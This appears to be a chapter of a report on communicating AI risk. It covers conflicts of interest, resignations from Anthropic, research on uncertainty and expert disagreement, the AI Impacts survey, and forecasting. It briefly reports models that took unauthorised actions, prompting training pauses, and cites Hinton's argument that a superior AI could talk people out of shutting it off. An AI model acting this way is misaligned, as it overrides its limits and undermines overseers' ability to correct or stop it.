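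Only a minority therefore see the warnings as marketing, as Landymore (2026) observed in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But the poll took place in an unusual week. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a widely read warning, and Amodei had published a long essay calling for a slowdown, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. The two answers are also compatible, because a chief executive can believe a warning and be glad of the publicity. And someone who is sure that company heads mean what they say may still doubt that they care about the public's interests.

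Sincerity matters less than it seems to, in any case. A listener who wants to know whether AI is dangerous should ask how much more likely the warning would be if the danger were real:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real / chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose the listener starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If a company would issue the warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not, the ratio is 1.5 and the listener should move to about 27%. Now suppose the speaker loses money by warning, and would do it 40% of the time if the danger is real and 10% if it is not. The ratio is 4, and the listener should move to 50%. (The numbers are invented to show the method.)

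Founders who started a company because they already feared AI would sincerely give the same general warning whatever their latest tests had found, so the warning adds little to what a listener already knew. A specific test result adds more, because an honest company could not have reported it if the test had come out differently. Actions that go against a company's commercial interests also add something. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions. OpenAI also said that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, which makes its actions as a whole harder to interpret.

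### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", that it uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement and supported it with three charges, summarised in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026): that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

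The signatories attacked Anthropic's honesty and goodwill, but not its competence. The text does not deny that AI is dangerous, though its signatories disagree about whether it is. Nate Soares, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, signed it alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. An investor could reasonably conclude from the list that people with opposite views of the danger distrust Anthropic, but a newspaper reader could just as easily conclude that talk of danger is a sales technique, which is the opposite of what Soares believes.

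Several signatories have interests in the matter. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes the open-weight models that Anthropic has warned about. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. The page lists their positions, so readers can see these interests. The Center for AI Safety's role is slightly less clear. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), its press release for the statement, the Center says it "joined" the coalition, but Constantin reports that the Center organised the effort.

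These interests don't determine whether the charges are true, any more than Anthropic's shares determine whether its warnings are. Readers can compare an old safety policy with a new one, read the prospectus, and look up a company's position on a bill, but they can't check in the same way whether Anthropic is "safe", because the signatories don't say what standard a company would have to meet.

### Leaving in order to speak

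When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he tried to pre-empt the charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he had worked there for four months and that employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

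Listeners can understand at once that this is a real sacrifice, but it does not remove every interest. Coxon still owned shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, which is Anthropic's main competitor, so he could in principle profit from damage to Anthropic. That motive is unlikely, because he criticized both companies and was harsher about OpenAI's staff. Nolan quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race.

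Giving up money shows that Coxon was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. Axios called him a whistleblower, which usually means someone who exposes wrongdoing, but Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that people under pressure in a race would later "have to cut corners". His warning was a forecast from someone who knew the culture of two companies, and he produced no document or test result that an outsider could examine.

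One resignation is also weak evidence about what other employees think. AI companies employ thousands of people, and a few would probably leave in alarm even if most of their colleagues were calm. Two researchers who stayed gave Coxon's claim more support. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Unlike Coxon, both still had access to the company's unreleased models. But they presumably also still had a financial interest in the company, so a sceptic can accuse them of marketing too.

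Contracts can restrict what employees say after they leave. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists exposed it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on an effective altruism forum, alleges that Anthropic had put similar clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after the criticism of OpenAI. Because some former employees may have signed such agreements, their silence is hard to interpret. Those who do speak can help listeners by saying whether they signed one.

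### Whether advocacy costs credibility

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear people will stop seeing them as impartial. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this fear in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six social media posts under his name, chosen at random. The posts ranged from a plain report of a finding to a call for a particular policy.

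The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of the six groups. People found him as credible when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants as when he simply reported a finding. They rated him lower only when he called for more nuclear power stations. None of the posts significantly changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

With about 206 people reading each post, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of roughly d = 0.28 or more. It could have missed a smaller loss of credibility, and such losses might add up for a scientist who speaks out for years. Each participant also saw only one post, with no opponent accusing the scientist of bias.

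Later work by the same research group, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), varied both the topic and the proposed solution, and found that people's judgement of the scientist depended on how controversial these were. Even a warning that recommends no policy can reveal a speaker's politics, or seem to. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* found that Americans sometimes guessed a scientist's political views from the risk he chose to discuss, and that these guesses could affect his credibility.

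Endorsing a political candidate more clearly damages credibility. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021 and told a random half of them about the endorsement. The others read about the journal's new visual design.

Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, and also trusted scientists in general less. When Zhang offered *Nature* articles about whether COVID-19 vaccines worked, these supporters asked for them over a third less often than Trump supporters who had read about the design. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign, at least by the time of the experiment, that the endorsement had changed anyone's view of either candidate.

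The two experiments differ in several ways, since one concerned an unknown individual and the other a famous institution during a bitter election. But there are good reasons to expect endorsements to do more harm than policy advice. A climate scientist who wants limits on carbon dioxide is drawing on what they study, and listeners can follow the reasoning, but no one can work out who should be president from atmospheric physics. A candidate also stands for positions on taxes, abortion and immigration, so millions of people will see a scientist who endorses that candidate as being on the other side in disputes that have nothing to do with science. That damages goodwill, the part of trust that matters so much in the King's survey.

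Public opinion of AI scientists is still much less partisan than public opinion of climate scientists. On a five-point scale, Walter and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 points in their views of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023. AI researchers can therefore still recommend policies to both parties, and they have more to lose than climate scientists if the public comes to associate them with one party.

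None of these experiments used AI researchers or company employees. Kotcher's fictional scientist had no obvious stake in power plants. A university researcher who calls for compulsory testing of large models will probably be seen the same way, but a company researcher who makes the same call may look like a lobbyist, especially if the company would benefit because it sells testing services or has already paid for the tests.

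Speakers can reduce the confusion by separating what they know from what they want. In a survey, University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans would give science 57% of the attention in policy debates and the public's values 42%. Americans appear to want both considered, so a researcher doesn't need to present a preference as a finding.

### A worked disclosure

Suppose a researcher at an AI company is about to tell a parliamentary committee that a new kind of model may be able to carry out cyberattacks without human help. A good disclosure takes less than a minute:

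> I run security tests for a company that sells this kind of model, and I own shares in it. The shares would probably lose value if you delayed the company's next release, and they might gain value if you passed rules that smaller companies could not afford to follow. I am speaking for myself, but the company's lawyers read my statement and removed one example. My contract does not let me describe unreleased models. An outside group has repeated one of the three tests I will mention, but you have only my word for the other two. I also support the bill before you, based on my own judgement about acceptable risk. A colleague who accepted every result could still oppose the bill.

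The researcher explains how the money could bias the testimony, which "I own shares" alone would not do, and admits that it could do so in either direction. The committee learns from the sentence about the lawyers that someone else shaped the evidence. The sentences about the tests matter most, because they show the committee where it can check the claims and where it can't. The last two sentences keep the bill separate from the findings, so a member who dislikes the bill has less reason to reject the findings.

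Some of the details would differ for a former employee. In his original post, Coxon could have disclosed his OpenAI shares, said whether he had signed any agreement limiting what he could say, and stated that he was describing a trend and not a specific breach. He told Axios about the shares and the lack of a breach, but a disclosure works best in the same place as the warning, and far fewer people will have read that interview than his post.

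Disclosing a financial interest can make a researcher less credible. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when they read that industry had funded the trial as when they read that the government had, and they discounted rigorous industry trials as well as weak ones. A researcher at an AI company should expect the same treatment, even with excellent evidence. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) found preliminary evidence that scientists who acknowledge their values can also seem less credible, although this depended on whether the audience shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against those values. But if a researcher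 doesn't disclose shares in an AI company and a journalist finds them later, the researcher will seem to have hidden them.

Disclosure can also make a speaker less careful. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. They suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was not disclosed and about $24 when it was. Perhaps they felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the listener had been warned, or expected the listener to discount the advice. The listeners did not discount it enough and ended up worse off than those who weren't told about the incentive. A researcher who has declared an interest should therefore check the claims that follow more strictly, and ideally ask someone with a different interest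 to check them too.

Sometimes nearly everyone who knows a subject has a stake in it. The Science Media Centre, a British press office that sends journalists comments from scientists, normally lists each expert's interests below their comments. For a report on public trust in science, it did not ask for declarations and instead noted that everyone quoted could be seen as having a stake. Frontier AI is close to this, since company staff hold shares, many critics work for rival companies or campaign groups, and academics often depend on companies for access to models. A list of interests helps listeners interpret what each person says but doesn't give them a neutral judge. They need results that people with conflicting interests can all reproduce, which is why it was useful that the nuclear regulator chose both a critic and an industry scientist for the Lewis review.

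## Saying how likely a danger is and how sure one is

Even after disclosing all their interests, speakers must decide how much doubt to admit. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two well-known researchers backed his warning. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of research on making AI act as people intend, as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Readers can't tell from that phrase whether Christiano is more or less worried than Hubinger. Hubinger's number is clearer, but readers may mistake his personal judgement for a measurement.

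### What admitting doubt does to credibility

A researcher can express doubt about a test result in three ways. The first is to give a range, error margin or probability, such as "the model broke into 30% to 50% of the systems" (technical uncertainty). The second is to say that something is not yet known, as in "we don't know whether this holds for larger models" (epistemic uncertainty). The third is to report that experts disagree, as in "another team thinks our test was too easy" (consensus uncertainty).

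*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications reporting 68 experiments on 38,947 people. Each experiment compared a message that admitted uncertainty with one that did not. Disagreement among experts accounted for most of the harmful effects and never had a helpful effect overall. Admitting a gap in knowledge sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Gustafson and Rice concluded that ranges and probabilities either helped or made no difference, but their table includes a partial exception, a 1995 study of chemical hazards in which people who saw a range trusted the source more but thought it less expert.

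*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) averaged the effect sizes from 43 articles, whereas Gustafson and Rice had noted only the direction of effects. In the table, "credibility" means belief in the source or the information, and "attitudes" means agreement with what the message supports.

| Type of uncertainty | Effect on credibility (d) | Effect on attitudes (d) |
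|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.09 | −0.05 (could be chance) |
| Consensus | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.12 |
| Technical | −0.06 (could be chance) | −0.15 |

All of these effects are small. Even with the largest, −0.15, a randomly chosen person who saw the uncertain message would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person who did not about 46 times in 100.

The two syntheses seem to contradict each other on technical uncertainty, which had no harmful effects in the first and the worst effect on attitudes in the second, though the figure for attitudes comes from only three studies. They mostly agree about credibility, since neither found a reliable loss. Guo and colleagues also counted some vague phrases, such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower", as technical uncertainty, while Gustafson and Rice treated vague wording as an admitted gap in knowledge. If vague wording causes the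 harm, that harm will appear under a different category in each synthesis. Many of the newer studies also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and people reacted worse to uncertainty about health than about technology or the environment.

The most recent synthesis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the 28 studies found no effect. Experts who hide doubt for fear of losing the audience's trust are therefore guarding against something that rarely happens. However, hardly any of this research concerns AI.

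An average effect near zero can also mean that opposite reactions cancel out. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, between 25% and 49% of people in several American studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Giving a range is probably less risky for AI scientists than for most, because Americans doubt their trustworthiness much more than their competence.

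### Numbers against vague words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared numerical ranges with verbal hedges in four experiments and a field trial on the BBC News website, with 5,633 people in total. In one comparison, some readers saw a single figure of 116,000 and others saw a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Even this wide range made no detectable difference to credibility. Verbal hedges slightly reduced trust in both the numbers and their source. A 2023 follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, confirmed that unquantified uncertainty makes information seem less trustworthy than a range does, although it reduced trust in the source in only one of two studies. These findings support giving a known range rather than replacing it with "there is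 some uncertainty around this figure".

Vague words also mean different things to different people, including the people who choose them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* recounts how American intelligence analysts agreed in 1951 to call an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. People who agree on the phrase "meaningful risk" could disagree just as widely about the odds.

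### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

Most public claims about what AI researchers think about the risk of extinction go back to one survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered them $50 to take part. In October 2023, 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with working addresses.

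For one question, respondents assumed that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each respondent also answered one of three direct questions, assigned at random.

| What people gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half of answers |
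|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome "(e.g. human extinction)", assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | not reported | not reported |
| AI progress leading to human extinction, or to a loss of human power that is as lasting and severe | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
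| Future AI advances causing the same "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. A speaker can therefore quote the mean to sound alarming or the median to sound calm without saying anything false.

The answers also break the rules of probability. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could end or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the mean answer was higher for the question about losing control, by a margin chance would rarely produce. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was also lower when people had to assume superhuman machines and divide 100% among five outcomes, although assuming such machines should, if anything, have raised it. Wording and format evidently change these numbers by several percentage points.

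#### Several true headlines

All of the following statements are accurate:

- The typical AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or something similar at 5%.
- More than a third of researchers give at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. (The exact share is 38%, and it ranges from 41% to 51% for the direct questions.)
- Most researchers think extinction is unlikely. (At least half gave 10% or less on every version, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.)

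*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a fourth figure, the mean of 14.4%, and calls it extinction risk, though the question also covered permanent disempowerment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the 38% more carefully and states that the question assumed AI that outperforms humans at everything.

A speaker with 20 seconds could say this:

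In an October 2023 survey, researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The typical answer was 5%, but answers varied widely, and more than four in ten researchers said 10% or higher. About one in seven of those invited replied. The estimates are personal judgements, and respondents may have changed their minds since.

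#### The critics and the replies

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the survey soon after its results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions and declined to take part, partly because some assumed that superhuman AI will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that the survey left out AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Others objected that some of AI Impacts' funding came from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to human existence.

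Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered criticisms of it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so researchers worried about AI had little reason to reply at a higher rate than others. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which is evidence against the idea that sceptics gave up in disgust. She also says that funding was easy to find, so the survey team had little reason to please anyone.

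Her best evidence is that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5%, so the result did not come from committed worriers. But this evidence makes another of Dietterich's complaints harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else.

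The data weaken Dietterich's point about assuming superhuman AI, because the question that made this assumption had the lowest mean answer. The low response rate remains a problem. If none of the people who didn't respond would have answered 10% or more, the true share giving such an answer would be about 6% instead of more than 40%. That is very unlikely, but the only evidence against it comes from indirect checks.

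Grace and her colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others that raises a further doubt. American graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they were shown the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that researchers who have thought hard about the issue give similar or slightly higher numbers. She adds that nobody had repeated the experiment. These replies are reasonable, but a speaker should not treat the difference between 5% and 8% as real.

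AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon, and they do not seem to have appeared since. The 2023 answers predate most of what the public now knows as AI, and opinion has probably shifted on at least one question, how fast AI should progress. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

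### Whether to give a number at all

Individual researchers also publish their own estimates, which people in the industry call p(doom), but these often describe different events. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Hubinger's estimate covers only the chance that everyone dies within a decade. One person could hold all three views without contradiction, so ranking the researchers' pessimism by these figures is a mistake.

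Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that numerical estimates of extinction risk have no data behind them. They sound scientific, make the speaker seem to know something the audience does not, and lend authority to what would otherwise be a wild claim. The American nuclear regulator lost credibility in this way over its one-in-5-billion figure. The engineers behind that figure had failure rates for pumps and valves to work from, but nobody has comparable data for civilisations.

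People who defend the numbers reply that giving none is worse. Anyone who favours or opposes a law is already assuming something about how likely the danger is, and a stated probability lets others challenge that assumption. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that even subjective estimates help governments set priorities. Grace argues more narrowly that the survey disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey can show that some are worried even if every individual estimate is poor.

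Both sides would accept a probability from someone with a good record. When American weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, according to Issues in Science and Technology, while experts on foreign affairs have generally been overconfident. Forecasters measure this with the Brier score:

score = (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not

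The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises a panel of experts who estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the mathematical Millennium Prize problems by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the panel said 81%, and the least optimistic quarter said 30%. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, settled the question in November 2026, so the first group scores about 0.04 and the second 0.49. One question is too few to judge forecasters by, but a few dozen would begin to show whose estimates deserve attention.

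Extinction forecasts cannot build a track record of this kind. Humanity's survival would not show that a 10% forecast was wrong, and after extinction nobody could check it. The closest substitute is the same person's record on smaller questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that superhuman AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate. This makes it harder to argue that such people simply misunderstand the technology, although predicting test scores well does not prove that they can judge the risk of catastrophe.

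On balance, a number is better than a word like "meaningful" if the speaker also explains what the number is based on. "I'd put it at roughly one in ten, and that is my judgement, not a calculation" tells listeners how likely the speaker thinks the danger is without presenting the estimate as a measurement. Someone who cannot narrow the chance further than 1% to 50% should give that range.

### False alarms and failed forecasts

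A warning of a 10% danger should come to nothing nine times in ten, and each of those times will look like a mistake unless the speaker gave the probability. In October 2005, most public health experts at a meeting on bird flu saw about a 10% chance that the virus would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. They expected it to kill about 15% of those infected, so they had good reason to raise the alarm. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the extensive news coverage never gave the probability of a pandemic. When no pandemic came, people who had assumed it was about 70% could reasonably conclude that the experts were alarmist.

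Repeated false alarms can do harm, as weather warnings show. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornado warnings over a period when about three in four were false alarms. In 2009 they reported that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. A rise of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Areas differ in other ways too, so false alarms may not explain all of the increase.

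In 2015, the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect people's decisions. Their volunteers had to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Very high rates of false alarms made people decide worse, but so did very low ones, presumably because the advice then missed some freezing nights. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both people's decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. AI researchers who warn about unlikely disasters cannot avoid false alarms either, but they can also say how likely each disaster is.

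The best-known failed forecast about AI gave no probability. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Nine years later American hospitals were short of radiologists and training more than ever. Software could spot particular problems on scans well, but radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the result. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Critics still bring up the radiologists when he warns about extinction. One failed forecast about jobs is weak evidence against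 a different claim, but he had called the forecast obvious and given career advice based on it.

Other warnings came true. In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, OpenAI and campaign groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which looked about five years ahead and warned that criminals would use synthetic speech to impersonate people. In 2019 thieves reportedly imitated a chief executive's voice to steal about €220,000 from a British energy company. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. The warning specified a method and a period, so readers could check it. But anyone who lists enough dangers will get some right, and the report also described a cleaning robot carrying a bomb into a finance ministry, which has not happened.

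Forecasts about AI also err by underestimating how fast it will progress. In 2023 the researchers in AI Impacts' survey expected AI to need about 27 years for an even chance of solving problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, and it took three. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts surveyed from 20 April 2026 gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the length of software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. People remember false alarms as failures of judgement but tend to forget reassurances that proved wrong.

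### Dating, conditioning and correcting a forecast

Speakers should give a calendar date rather than a number of years, because listeners misremember periods. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which means by 2036 when counted from September 2026. Shendruk quotes this correctly but restates it a few lines later as 2030. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives no period. "By the end of 2036" is harder to distort. The date the forecast was made matters just as much, because headlines still rely on a three-year-old survey.

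A forecast needs to define its event in terms an outsider could apply. When the Forecasting Research Institute asks when artificial general intelligence will arrive, it describes a system on sale that beats nine out of ten professionals at 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Hinton's forecast would look much better today if it had been "by 2021, software will match radiologists at finding lung tumours on scans", and it would not have given anyone a reason to abandon medicine.

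Forecasts about danger also depend on what people do about it. If a warning leads a government to act, the forecast may turn out wrong because the action reduced the danger. Speakers can avoid this by stating what response their forecast assumes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 12% if companies carry on as they are and 4% if a law makes outside testing compulsory, and thinks the law has an even chance of passing. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4% = 8%. But a legislator who hears only "8%" misses the most useful part, which is that the researcher expects the law to cut the risk by two-thirds.

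Estimates are also hard to compare when the questions set different conditions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the Harvard audience's much higher estimates partly to the kind of people who attend such events and partly to a condition, added to the researchers' question, that AI development continues "unimpeded".

When a forecast changes or fails, the speaker should publish the old number, the new one and the reason, in the same place as the original. There is no disgrace in revising a forecast. In a single year, AI Impacts' respondents moved the date by which they saw an even chance of superhuman machines from 2060 to 2047. Hinton fairly explained what he had meant by his radiology forecast, but he did so nine years later, in a newspaper, long after the remark had become a standard joke about AI experts.

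Even a prompt correction will not reach everyone. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* that the survey question did not support this description, and the institute reworded the description. Wladawsky-Berger's summary from December 2025 repeats the original.

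## Speaking for a field that disagrees

Evan Hubinger could put a number on his own fear, but it is harder for a researcher to tell a committee what AI researchers in general think, because they disagree. Audiences react badly to disagreement among experts, which accounted for most of the harmful effects in the experiments on uncertainty that Gustafson and Rice reviewed.

Hiding the disagreement would be dishonest and ineffective. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, and LeCun has publicly contradicted the other two about AI risk since 2023. If a researcher claims that the experts are united, journalists will probably ask LeCun for comment.

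### How audiences react to a dispute

Chinn and Hart (2022), in *Can't You All Just Get Along?*, tested how people respond to reading about scientists arguing. They showed 1,995 Americans news coverage of real research on politically uncontested subjects. One group read that a large majority of researchers agreed with the findings, and another read that earlier studies contradicted them. A third group read about the same dispute with insults added. In that version, an outside scientist called the work a "garbage study" by "idiot authors", according to Van Witsen in *Scientists behaving badly*.

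People trusted the scientists most when the story described agreement, less when it described a polite dispute, and least when the dispute included insults. Their trust in science as a whole also fell when the scientists disagreed, but insults made no further difference.

Chinn and Hart found that people paid more attention to stories about agreement than to stories about conflict. They had expected conflict to attract more readers, as it does in politics. Chinn suggested to The Badger Herald that people "wait and see" and ignore contested findings until scientists settle them. That is sensible for a new claim about diet, but waiting on a warning about AI is effectively a decision to let companies keep building in the meantime.

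Insults may matter less on subjects where people already have opinions. Schmid and Werner (2023) ran four experiments with 3,226 Americans on social media arguments about vaccination and GM food. In *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, they report that hostility had only trivial to small effects on how persuasive people were. But those arguments were between defenders of established science and people who deny it, while disputes about AI are often between qualified researchers, which is closer to what Chinn and Hart studied.

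### What AI researchers dispute

The table shows four well-known positions and when their holders stated them.

| Who | How capable AI will become, and how soon | Whether control is hard | Which harms matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (2023) | Smarter than people, quite possibly within 20 years | Yes, and nobody yet knows how to do it | Misuse by people soon, loss of control later |
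| Yann LeCun (2023–2024) | Human level perhaps in about ten years, but not with language models | No, it is an engineering problem | A few companies controlling the AI that everyone relies on |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (April 2025) | As important as electricity, but over decades | Not much harder than for other powerful technologies | Inequality, job losses and concentrated power |
| Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major (March 2023) | The question distracts from what companies are doing now | Companies are what need controlling | Exploited workers, stolen data, fake media and concentrated power |

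Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds in 2023. Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 years away, and he left Google that May to speak freely about the danger. He argues that more control would help a system achieve almost any goal, and that a system much cleverer than people could talk them out of switching it off. In December 2024 he put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%.

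Both have since started to propose solutions. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Two months later Hinton suggested giving AI something like a mother's concern for her baby. Bengio wrote in the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) that working with its many experts "has left me hopeful". But both continue to warn about the risks, and in October 2025 they signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

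LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He thinks language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan well enough to reach human level, and that engineers will make their successors safe while designing them, much as they did with jet engines. In October 2024 he estimated that human-level AI was about ten years away, which is well inside Hinton's range, so they disagree much more about the danger than the timing. At the end of 2025 LeCun left Meta to found a company based on his alternative to language models, so he now has a financial interest in being right about them.

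In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an ability and adopting it. They expect hospitals, courts and companies to take decades to reorganise around AI, as factories did with electricity. That would leave time to find problems and fix them with familiar tools, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. This counts against the expectation of slow adoption, though it is much easier to start using a chatbot than to reorganise a hospital.

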